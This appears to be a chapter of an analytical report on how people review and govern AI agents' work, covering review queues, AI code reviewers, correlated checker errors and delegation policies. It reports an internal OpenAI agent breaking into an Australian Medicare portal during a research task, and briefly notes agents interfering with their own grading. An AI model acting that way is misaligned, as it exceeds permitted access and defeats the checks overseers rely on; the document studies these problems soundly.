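Pan and colleagues give a different reason for leaving each of the four tasks to people. People should select reductions because they know what their community needs, though an agent could ask for that information. They should construct the examples because this takes creativity and they will be the users. They should verify algorithms because AI reasons poorly about hard problems and research mathematics was "largely unsolved". That reason was already doubtful in April 2026, and it is out of date now that AI has produced more proofs. People should handle merges because these are critical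 to security and someone with a long memory must be responsible, which would remain true even if AI got better at mathematics.

The project let agents help with these four jobs but did not test whether they could do them. One agent searches the library for gaps worth filling before a person selects what to add, and another checks whether the cited papers support a proposal. People still made the decisions, but agents did much of the work leading up to them.

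None of the maintainers had written in the library's programming language before. They could hardly have relied on reading its 170,000 lines, so they concentrated on the mathematics, worked examples and the program's behaviour, which they understood. Agents acting as new users found about 50 further defects that the ordinary tests had missed. This approach suits a library in which every item has a precise definition and a known right answer for small cases. A team building an online shop would have fewer such answers to check against.

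### Why review is slow

Developers complain that review has become the slow part of their work, and 69 per cent of those in Wu's survey agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with agents. This problem has at least three possible causes, which call for different remedies.

| Possible cause | What should speed up review most |
|---|---|
| Agents write worse code | Better agents, or more revision before anyone else reads the code |
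| Agents write more code | More reviewers, or fewer changes for each of them |
| The reviewer did not write it | Explanations, worked examples, or having the reviewer try the task first |

METR's study supports the first explanation for the agents of 2024 and 2025. In Wu's survey, 65 per cent of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. The rate of reversals stayed flat at the company in He's study, which is evidence against the first explanation, at least for faults serious enough for someone to undo the change.

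The evidence for volume is stronger. At that company, the load on each reviewer doubled. Epoch AI studied 7,524 merged pull requests in the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Using estimates by AI models, it found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than an experienced developer could in 24 hours without AI. A reviewer with ordinary working hours may struggle to read that much.

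Even a modest increase in volume can cause long delays. If changes arrive at random at an average of $\lambda$ a day, and a reviewer can handle $\mu$ a day with some variation in how long each takes, a standard formula for queues gives the average time from submission to decision as

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} \text{ days}.$$

A reviewer who can handle ten changes a day and receives eight takes half a day on average to return each one. At 9.5 a day, the average is two days, so a 19 per cent rise in changes quadruples the delay even though each review takes as long as before. If 16 arrived every day, the backlog would grow until the reviewer got help or read less carefully, and there were signs of both at the company in He's study. The median response time of the reviewers Yu and colleagues followed rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 in the second, while they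 commented less. The longer delay looks more like changes waiting in a queue than slower reading.

Reviewers have always read code that somebody else wrote, but when an agent writes it, the person who submits the change may not know the code either. A colleague who asks why the new search skips certain products could once expect an answer from the programmer who wrote it. The participant in Qiao's study who hadn't looked at any files could not have given one. The developer therefore has to check unfamiliar code before submitting it, and the colleague who reviews it afterward has nobody to ask.

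*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses blog posts and Reddit threads to map such causes, with 67 proposed links between them. Its main claim is that agents can make software better or worse depending on reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review. Since the map summarises opinions, it is most useful as a list of hypotheses to test.

An experiment could separate the three causes by recording reading time and waiting time separately for each change. Reviewers would receive changes of similar size written by agents and by people, without knowing which were which, and some changes would contain planted faults. If agents' changes took longer to read, the code would be the cause. Some reviewers would get five changes a day and others fifteen, to test whether a heavier load only lengthens the wait or also makes people miss more faults.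 For a third comparison, some reviewers would attempt the task themselves before reading the agent's solution. METR's maintainers already recorded how long each blind review took, so comparing those times for changes of similar size would be an easy way to begin.

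## Can AI systems do the checking?

When people cannot review everything that agents write, they can have other agents review it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) counted 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review, or 8.8 per cent of those it identified. If AI can check work as well as people can, people's role in checking results is no more secure than their role in producing them. How well AI checks work depends a good deal on what a person gives it to check against.

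### Grading against written criteria

The simplest AI checker is a model that takes a piece of work and a list of criteria, then marks whether the work meets each one. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the criteria are factual checks, such as whether a calculated value falls within a set tolerance. The AI grader agreed with human raters 96.2 per cent of the time, compared with 99.8 per cent agreement among the raters themselves.

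Agreement is much lower when graders have to judge quality. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of work from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare pieces of work without telling them which came from AI. The tasks took a professional seven hours on average, and a single comparison took over an hour. Two experts agreed 70.8 per cent of the time, while a grader built on GPT-5 agreed with an expert 65.7 per cent of the time. If there were no ties, chance agreement would be about 50 per cent.

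*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a similar pattern for answers to business cases, which graders scored in percentage points.

| Work and measure | AI and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| *MKA*: same verdict on a factual criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues: agreement on which work is better | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*: scores within ten points | 40% | 46.7% |

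In each case the AI grader comes within seven points of the human rate. That is more useful to an employer for factual criteria than for quality, because experts often disagree about quality, and matching one of them doesn't show that the verdict is right. The GPT-5 grader also agreed with experts less when it assessed OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own answers, and do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

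A person still has to supply the criteria, or something to derive them from. In the business study, AI also wrote the criteria, and the human graders found them acceptable. But the AI worked from instructors' model solutions, and the manager of the online shop has no such solution for next winter's plan.

### Reviewer agents

A reviewer agent reads a proposed change to a program, looks through the surrounding code, sometimes runs it, and then writes comments or a verdict. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how many bugs such agents find, using 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that a person had found, half of them before the change was merged and half afterwards. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9 per cent of the bugs in its first five comments, at an average cost of $2.97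 a review. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, identified 47.7 per cent.

On a large company's private code, agents did up to 25.5 per cent worse. More of the bugs there could not be found from the change alone and required knowledge of the rest of the project. The benchmark counts only the bugs an agent finds, so an agent could score well while raising many false alarms.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured how often AI reviewers accept wrong code and reject correct code. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI reviewers. The team had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter checks showed that 55 were wrong. The best reviewer, Opus 5.5 on its high-effort setting, accepted 45 per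 cent of the wrong changes and rejected 6 per cent of the correct ones. Across all models and settings, reviewers accepted 45 to 78 per cent of the wrong changes and rejected 6 to 20 per cent of the correct ones.

These cases were unusually difficult because every wrong change had already passed one set of tests. If one in six incoming changes were wrong, the best reviewer would raise the share of correct code from 83 per cent to 91 per cent. The reviewer may be better than this suggests, because the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, so accepting some of them could have been reasonable.

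### An AI reviewer on the Linux kernel

Volunteers and company engineers review changes to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, by email. An AI system called Sashiko now reviews those changes too. According to LWN's *The Sashiko patch-review system*, its developer Roman Gushchin tested it on 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed, and it found 53 per cent of them. The Sashiko project estimates from limited manual checks that the rate of false alarms is "well within 20% range".

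*Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026), an outside study, covers one month of Sashiko's emailed reports. Maintainers replied to 21.2 per cent of the emails and confirmed a bug in 9.3 per cent. The unconfirmed reports were not necessarily false alarms, since most of them got no reply. Maintainers confirmed a bug in about 44 per cent of the emails they answered.

Kernel developers disagree about whether Sashiko's AI reviews are good enough. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Andrew Morton wants to make Sashiko a mandatory part of reviewing the kernel's memory management and points out that about 60 per cent of its reviews find a real bug. Lorenzo Stoakes objects that this rate is per review rather than per comment. If each review contained five comments, as few as six of the 50 comments in ten reviews might be right, and a maintainer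 would have to read the other 44 to find them.

OpenAI lets its code reviewer miss some faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a comment is worth making only if the expected saving exceeds the time needed to check it plus the expected loss from a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a wrong one does damage to trust equivalent to another five minutes. Comments are then worth making only if at least 23 per cent are correct. If a correct comment saved ten hours, 2.5 per cent would be enough. A reviewer should therefore flag possible serious faults on much weaker evidence than it needs for small mistakes.

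Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the AI reviewer's comments. The rest include both false alarms and correct comments that nobody thought worth acting on. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54 per cent of respondents said AI comments were incomplete at least half the time.

### Rules that the checker does not know

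A reviewer agent can recognise many common programming mistakes, but it may have no way to recognise a broken business rule. If nothing tells it that the shop must sell its winter coats, it has no reason to flag a search that puts them last. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small, contrived experiments in which Claude found all five bugs of a familiar kind every time. For bugs that broke unstated rules, it caught anywhere from none to all of them, depending on how much the code revealed about the rule.

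AI reviewers did especially badly on the instruction files that tell agents how to work on a project. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that two of the better reviewers caught 3 to 4 per cent of the flaws people had flagged in these files. The low figure partly reflects the measure, since people don't flag every flaw and a review can be useful without repeating their comments. But the measure doesn't as easily explain why one reviewer praised a file's folder structure when a person had complained that it referred to a folder that didn't exist.

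Agents can also write tests, which then check every later version of the program with almost no extra effort. But if an agent misunderstands the job, its tests will probably repeat the misunderstanding. If it wrongly assumes that search should rank products by last month's sales, its tests will pass even though the coats come last in October.

AI-written tests can be too strict as well. The stricter tests in Shen's experiment came partly from a language model, and their creators repaired 53 of the 500 sets by hand because those sets required details of one particular solution. Shen and colleagues found further cases when they rechecked their sample, including tests that failed a change only because it named a helper function or worded a message differently. People therefore have to decide which behaviour the job requires and which details the programmer may choose.

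A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, where tests cover only some. A person specifies a property that a program must have, an agent writes the program and a formal proof that it has that property, and a proof checker confirms each step of the proof. Suppose the person asks for a program that sorts products by price and requires every price in the output to be at least as high as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so she also has to require that the output contain exactly the products that went in. She also has to decide which assumptions to accept. For example, a proof that customers never see sold-out coats may assume that the warehouse's stock figures are right.

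### When checkers make the same mistakes

Employers often hope to make up for a weak checker by adding another, but how much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same faults. Suppose a program has 1,000 faults and each checker misses 10 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, the second checker catches 90 of the 100 faults that the first one misses, so together they miss 1 per cent. If they miss exactly the same faults, together they still miss 10 per cent.

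Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If each checker misses a fraction $m$ of the faults and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, then the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

A correlation of 0 gives 1 per cent and a correlation of 1 gives 10 per cent.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how correlated AI checkers' errors are. They had models choose the better of two answers and compared the choices with an answer key. Their main panel of ten judges consisted of five small open models, each run with two sets of instructions. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. At that level, two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of mistakes would both miss about 3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. By a standard formula, the ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent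 ones.

Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. With that correlation, the two checkers would both miss the same 6 per cent. If three judges were each right 92 per cent of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 98 per cent of the time. The majority vote of these three models was right 93 per cent of the time, hardly better than a single judge.

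Some of this correlation may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong on a question, three accurate judges will all disagree with it and appear to share an error. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to a tenth of the key's answers made little difference for the small models, but those models were wrong more than a third of the time. For judges that are wrong only 8 per cent of the time, a few errors in the key would matter much more.

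It is less clear whether using a second checker from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, as did models that were individually more accurate. In the newer study, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three models from Google. Mixing leading models with weaker ones gave more independent evidence, but the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models.

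Changing the type of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built for such judgements and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. The researchers could not tell whether this came from similar training, overly literal reading or conventions the human raters had never written down. If unwritten conventions are the cause, writing them down would help more than adding another judge.

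Many teams don't seek an independent check. Among pull requests written by GitHub's Copilot agent and reviewed by AI, Copilot itself reviewed 95.7 per cent. Asking the same model to repeat a review adds little. When Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 repeat 20 of its reviews, it reached the same verdict every time.

### False confidence and human blind spots

Catalini and colleagues call AI-led verification an illusion. They argue that it makes checking look feasible for many more tasks, so a firm believes that most of its agents' work has been verified. But if the agent and the checker fail in the same ways, the remaining mistakes are those neither can detect, and the work can drift from what people wanted while the reported figures stay the same.

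Hossain's figures give a rough idea of how large this effect might be. A manager who assumes that her two checkers are independent expects ten of the 1,000 faults to remain. With a correlation of 0.56, about 60 would remain. One checker would leave 100, so the second is still worth having. But the manager might, for example, dismiss her human reviewers because she expects only ten faults and finds that tolerable. The correlation comes from judging answers to questions, and it may be higher or lower for faults in code.

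Human reviewers have blind spots too. Every bug in the Sashiko project's test had got past people, so the project describes its AI reviewer as in some sense "already above the human level". That comparison is unfair because people automatically score zero on such a test, but it does show that they miss many bugs AI can find. People also become more lenient as they review more of an agent's work, a pattern Yu and colleagues saw for three different agents.

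Safety depends on whether people and AI miss the same things, and the bugs that Yang and colleagues collected give some indication. The best agent did somewhat worse on bugs that human reviewers had missed, finding 64.2 per cent of them compared with 79.6 per cent of those the reviewers had caught. Across the whole collection, treated as one sample, the correlation between human and AI misses is about 0.17, well below the 0.56 among the three leading models. Human review thus seems to add something that another AI reviewer might not. However, the collection includes only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it provides no evidence about bugs that both people and AI have missed.

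People were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at finding severe bugs. This difference partly supports the reply to Catalini. Human checking is imperfect, but a firm that removes it is left with AI checkers that are more like one another than like a person.

Agents have also sometimes interfered with their own grading, so an employer can't assume an automated check is reliable if the agent can influence it.

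### AI that helps people check

AI can make the human checker's job easier instead of replacing her. In a *critique*, a model points out possible faults and a person decides which are real. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT in 2024, and its current reviewer developed from that work. The method depends on Leike's claim that confirming a fault is much easier than finding it.

A recent system for the Linux kernel is meant to speed up confirmation by turning one of Sashiko's written reports into a small program that triggers the suspected bug, so the maintainer can run it and see the failure. According to *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, maintainers replied to 35 of 49 such reports and confirmed 34 of them. That is far above the 9.3 per cent for Sashiko's ordinary emails. The two groups are not directly comparable, because a false report can't produce a working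 demonstration, so the system had already removed many of the false alarms. This filtering also makes the system useful, because maintainers no longer have to read those false alarms.

Written comments may help less. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and didn't finish sooner or feel more confident. The AI's comments drew their attention to whatever the AI had noticed. This casts doubt on the estimate from Yang's own benchmark that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1 per cent of the bugs. That estimate adds up what each found separately, so it assumes that people would confirm everything the agent found and still find everything they had found without it.

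*Debate* is a more ambitious proposal. As in the experiment with handwritten digits, two AI systems argue opposite sides, but here the judge is a person. She doesn't need to know the answer as long as she can follow the argument. One system might argue that the shop's new search is ready for customers, while the other looks for a customer the search would fail. The hope is that a lie is easier to expose than to defend when a capable opponent is looking for flaws.

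Debate fails if neither side can find the flaw. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a review in which more than 80 agents agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a particular security hole. Some had been assigned to attack the claim. A single practical test showed that there was no hole. The review wasn't a debate before a human judge, but it suggests that telling a model to disagree doesn't give it knowledge the others lack. An experiment, or a program that triggers the bug, can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the models' judgments.

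### Releasing code that nobody has read

AI now does much of the verification where someone can state the criteria, and a growing share of the work of finding bugs. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agent-written pull requests with a recorded review, AI alone reviewed 57.6 per cent and people alone reviewed 8.1 per cent. A maintainer may still have looked at a change without commenting, and may have made the final decision to merge it.

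At Meta, AI sometimes makes that decision too. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released over 331,000 of them into the company's code, some without any human review. The system first excludes certain kinds of code, including code subject to financial reporting law. A risk model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Finally, a language model reads the change and must report confidence of at least 8 out of 10 that everything in it belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code. If a bot wrote the change, people can stop it during a short delay before release.

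Developers reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Most of that difference could come from how Meta chose the changes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, and the risk model places 60 of those among the riskiest 1,000. Before any review, 6 per cent of the riskiest group would then cause an incident, compared with 0.4 per cent of the rest. The results show that Meta can identify changes that are safe to release this way, but not that its AI reviews code better than its engineers do.

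Meta has therefore handed over part of acceptance for routine work. Its engineers used to accept these changes one at a time. Now they decide which kinds of change qualify, how much risk to allow and which tools to trust. They have already relaxed the risk limit once, from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half. A tool for making automated changes is no longer eligible if it causes an incident. The company remains responsible for what it releases, and it has kept people on the changes where a mistake would do the most damage. Similarly, the shop manager could let agents correct spelling in product descriptions without asking her, but still decide herself whether to release a new way of ranking coats.

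## Should people keep setting goals and accepting results if AI can do both?

If agents learn to choose projects and judge results at least as well as the shop manager does, she might still want to keep both jobs, but her reasons would concern authority, the right to decide, rather than ability. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation involves more than splitting a job into pieces. Whoever delegates must also settle who may decide what, who must see that the work gets done, and who answers for the outcome. Different parties can hold these roles. For example, the manager can let an agent choose how to rank products and still be the person customers complain to.

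### The argument from control of both ends

Many people hope that keeping the beginning and the end of the work will keep humans in charge of what AI does. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People choose the goal.
2. People accept or reject the result.
3. So what happens follows people's goals.

Besides these two premises, the conclusion requires that nothing important happen before the review. The goal must settle the choices that matter, or the reviewer must be able to see those choices in the result. She must also be able to tell a good result from a bad one, and the options she is given must leave her a real choice. Any of these conditions can fail even when people formally set the goals and accept the results.

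### A breach before anyone reviewed a result

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June it found that it could run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything.

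OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company's response.

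Both premises could be true in a case like this. The goal was harmless, and a person could have rejected the finished report on medical spending. But rejecting the report would not have undone the break-in, and a reviewer who saw only the report might have liked it more because its figures were unusually detailed. Services Australia had no part in choosing the goal or accepting the result, so OpenAI's control over both would have done little to protect the agency.

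The case is good evidence that a review at the end can come too late. But the agent lacked normal safeguards, so we can't infer much from it about how often public products do such things.

The hopeful argument works better when the result stays a draft until someone approves it. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reversible actions, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it, making a financial trade or deleting a database. If the shop's agent builds the new search on a copy of the website, the manager can reject it and only the work is wasted. But customers will see the results before she does if the agent experiments on the live site. For irreversible actions, people need to limit what the agent may do along the way as well as review the result at the end.

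### Choices that the goal leaves open

Even when an agent harms nobody, it has to make decisions that its instructions don't cover. Suppose the manager's request leaves 20 such decisions open, each with two reasonable options. Then $2^{20}$, or just over a million, versions of the search fit her request, and she sees only one. She can reject it if she dislikes it, but approving it doesn't show that she would have preferred it to the rest.

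Most of those decisions won't matter to her, and she can ask for changes. The problem is the few that matter but that she can't see in the result, such as the old rule that ranks coats by last month's sales. When she accepts the search, she also accepts that rule, although she never chose it.

Gaps like this can widen when agents pass work to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of orders people carry out without thinking. An agent with a wide zone passes on any request that doesn't break a safety rule, even one that has drifted from what the person meant. If each handover preserves the person's meaning 98 per cent of the time, ten in a row preserve it about 82 per cent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues recommend building agents that notice when a permissible request is ambiguous in context and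 check with a person. In the tests with missing details, agents often failed to do that.

### Approval in name only

A reviewer who can't judge the work can still reject it, but she has no good way to decide when to. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting someone in this position mainly to absorb liability. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a role a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the reviewer protects the system, or the company that built it, by taking the blame.

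They propose making approval harder in cases that deserve attention. Routine actions would go through without interruption, but for uncertain or unusual ones, the reviewer would have to write down her reasons or do a step herself. If she has to approve actions too often, she will start doing it by habit, as many of Anthropic's testers probably did when they let a dangerous command through.

Suppose a reviewer has an hour a day for careful review. If she reviews all 120 of the day's requests, she has 30 seconds for each. If she reviews only six, she has ten minutes for each, which may be enough to find a serious mistake. But if an AI system picks the six, she never sees the cases it wrongly treats as routine. Her approval is then better evidence that those six requests are sound, but it is no evidence about the other 114.

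### Who drafts the options

Agents increasingly draft the options people choose from, and this can shape the choice even when a person knows exactly what she wants. Suppose there are ten possible projects for the winter, and a manager could rank all ten if she thought of them. The agent shows her three. If those are her sixth, eighth and ninth favourites, she will choose the sixth. The agent can get her to choose any project except her bottom two by showing it alongside two she likes less. She still makes the final decision, and she prefers her choice to the other two options she saw.

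This can happen without the agent intending it. If the agent favours projects whose success it can measure, it might offer three ways to speed up the website and never mention the delivery charges.

Human advisers have always had this power over busy managers and ministers, who cope by asking several people and knowing something about the subject. The manager could ask a second agent for projects that the first left out, but leading models make many of the same mistakes and may leave out the same projects too. Writing down a few ideas of her own before she looks at the agent's list would probably help more.

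### Reasons to reserve the decisions for people

One reason for people to keep these decisions is accountability. When something goes wrong, the people affected want someone who can explain the decision, pay for the damage and perhaps lose a job over it. An AI agent has no money or career of its own. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation, points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. The first option works only if an insurer or a company agrees to cover the agent's liability.

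A person can be accountable for results without reviewing each one, though. A shop owner answers for mistakes by employees whose work she never saw, and Meta answers for code that its system releases without human review. Accountability requires that somebody be liable and have enough control to deserve that liability. The owner can have that control by choosing which agents to use, limiting what they may do and paying for checks.

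For work that is hard to verify, Tomašev and colleagues describe contracts under which the task automatically counts as successful unless the client objects within a set period and puts up a deposit. The agent's side also puts up a deposit, which a panel of experts or AI systems can take away. If the manager had a week to object to the new search but the sales figures took two weeks to arrive, the work would count as accepted before she knew whether to accept it. If she later discovered a problem, the agent's reputation would suffer, but she wouldn't get her money back.

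Legitimacy is a stronger reason to keep people involved in public decisions. Suppose a town council has to close one of its two libraries, and an AI system can predict with near certainty which one the residents would vote to close. Closing that library without a vote would produce the same outcome, but the residents would have had no say, and those who wanted to keep it open would have less reason to accept the decision. This argument is much weaker for decisions like how fast a shop's search should be, since nobody has a right to vote on them.

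A person's goals are also hers to set. If an agent correctly predicts that the owner would expand into children's clothes, she still hasn't decided to do it. She might change her mind while thinking it over, and making such decisions may be part of the value of running her own shop. Measuring how well the agent predicts her choices therefore doesn't settle whether it should make them for her.

But she can also use her right to set goals by letting an agent choose some of them, just as people ask a friend to pick the restaurant. The argument therefore supports her right to make the decision and to take it back more than it supports making every choice herself. She might decide which tasks to delegate by using a distinction from Tomašev and colleagues. Tasks with objective, checkable results need little trust, while tasks whose success depends on preference, such as designing a compelling logo,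 typically need a person to specify what she values and respond to drafts.

### Writing down what an agent may decide

If people hand over some decisions and keep others, they need to know which are which. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) say that teams often leave this division implicit in an agent's prompt and the tools it can use. They propose two documents to make it explicit.

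In the first, an Agency Justification Record, the team assesses whether the job needs an agent at all. A job is a good candidate if nobody can lay out the steps in advance, it involves messy information such as clinical notes, it spans several computer systems, people can check progress along the way, and they can limit the harm. The team must also state in advance what measurable advantage the agent should have over simpler methods, which makes it harder to declare success whatever happens. For an agent that coordinates hospital discharges, the target is a reduction in delays of at least 20 per cent over 90 patient episodes.

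The hospital agent passes, but a code-review agent fails because its steps are predictable, its inputs are structured, it only needs to read one set of files and it offers little gain. Arora and colleagues conclude that a language model with a suitable prompt would be enough for code review.

The second document, an Agentic Delegation Policy, sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose and those it may never take. It also lists conditions under which the agent must stop, since "keep trying" is itself a decision about requirements. Arora and colleagues fill in the policy for both examples, although in practice the rejected example would not reach this stage.

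| | Hospital discharge agent | Code review agent |
|---|---|---|
| **May do alone** | Read the patient's chart and compare lists of medicines | Read changes and run automated checks |
| **May propose** | Discharge instructions, for a clinician to approve | Comments, for a developer to approve |
| **May never do** | Sign discharge orders or send instructions to the patient | Merge changes or alter protected parts of the project |
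| **Must stop when** | Chart data stay missing for two hours, or a clinician overrides it | The change is closed, or the developer dismisses every suggestion |

A policy like this covers the work between setting the goal and accepting the result, which is missing from the hopeful argument. It would also help with unstated rules, which agents broke every time in Huang's experiment. The manager could forbid her agent from showing old stock figures or touching the payment system, even if doing so would make the search faster.

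People can still approve written instructions without reviewing them. The hospital agent drafts the instructions, and a tired clinician may sign them without reading. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight is often designed into a system but missing when the system is used. They developed their documents with two senior practitioners and have not yet tested them on real systems. A written prohibition also needs enforcement. One might have stated that OpenAI's agent must not enter systems without permission, but a network filter that blocked unapproved sites would have been a better guarantee.

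Tomašev and colleagues would build enforcement into permissions. An agent that passes on part of its task would pass on only the access needed for that part, and the system would cancel the access of any agent that behaved suspiciously. They would also delegate a task only when its outcome can be verified precisely. If it can't, the system should split the task into smaller pieces until each has a test. This works for much of software, but splitting a task can lose what mattered about the whole. Every part of a winter plan, from the size of the coat order to the date of the sale, might pass its test even though the overall plan is bad.

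### Why formal control may be weak

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers of industrial plants automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators. Operators then had to watch a process that rarely went wrong and take over when it did. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose their skill at running a plant when they no longer run it. Bainbridge also saw that operators would have difficulty checking a computer's decisions. If the plant uses the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operators have no sound basis for overruling it.

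Tomašev and colleagues think the same will happen with agents. If agents handle 990 of every 1,000 cases and pass on the ten hardest, people will face those ten without the practice they used to get from the others. Organisations can pay for practice, as airlines do when they train pilots in simulators. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could have done, and asking experts to write down their reasons or imagine how a decision might fail. All of this costs money, and the expense gets harder to justify as agents improve.

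In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

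Green was writing mainly about systems that score or classify people. Reviewers may do better when an AI system gives them evidence they can test, such as a program that triggers a suspected bug. His proposal allows for this because he asks for evidence about each form of oversight instead of assuming that any human reviewer is good enough. Planting a dangerous command to see who notices, as Anthropic did, is a good way to get that evidence. A hospital could add a few wrong doses to draft instructions and count how many the clinicians catch before anything reaches a patient.

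In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people across whole societies could lose influence even if no AI system seizes power. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI replaces people in those roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to them, even if people keep their votes and legal rights. Losing influence in one area could also weaken people in another, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to shape the law.

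On this view, every manager could set the goals and accept the results while competition determined which goals survived. An owner is free to keep staff she no longer needs, but if her competitors cut theirs, she may lose customers to them and have to close her shop.

One reply is that voters can still respond while they have influence, for example by taxing AI companies or spreading their ownership. Another is that AI could strengthen ordinary people by giving them advice and representation that only the rich can afford now. How convincing these replies are depends on timing, because a reform that most people would support today may be impossible to pass once the institutions responsible for passing it no longer depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue for how people could lose influence but don't measure how much they have already lost, so it is hard to say how urgent the problem is.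 Their argument does show, however, that keeping the formal right to decide is not enough.

### The missing junior loop

People who will check agents' work in 2040 need a way to learn how. Catalini and colleagues argue that expertise in checking comes largely from doing the work, and that agents are taking over the simple tasks beginners used to learn on, which they call the "missing junior loop". Juniors who work beside experts also learn which few details matter, and a checker needs to know that.

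In their equation, the growth of expertise depends on education multiplied by practice, with a weight on each. Practice includes real and simulated work, and an hour of simulation counts for less than an hour of real work if the simulation is imperfect. Existing expertise also decays at a steady rate, as people forget, retire or fall behind.

Because education and practice are multiplied, people who get no practice gain no expertise, however much education they have. With equal weights, cutting practice to a quarter halves the rate at which people gain expertise, and restoring that rate would take four times as much education. If expertise decays by 5 per cent a year, about 60 per cent of it would remain after ten years without new learning. Simulation can replace lost practice, but if an hour of it teaches half as much as an hour of real work, a trainee who loses 20 hours of work a week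 needs 40 hours of simulation a week.

Catalini and colleagues chose the form of this equation, so it can't prove that practice is essential. It also leaves out what people learn by checking agents' work, although the shop manager learned a good deal about search from work she never did herself. If reviewing teaches people to review, expertise would shrink more slowly than the equation implies. Catalini and colleagues also think AI could use simulation to create better practice than an ordinary apprenticeship.

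Experts face a related problem that Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". Each time an expert corrects an agent, she creates an example the next agent can learn from. She might prefer to keep her knowledge to herself, but if she refuses the work, a competitor with similar knowledge will be paid to do it. Because agents will learn to check the work, the shortage of human checkers is less of a threat to its quality. But fewer people could then tell whether the agents' verdicts deserve their trust, which makes the problem of authority worse.

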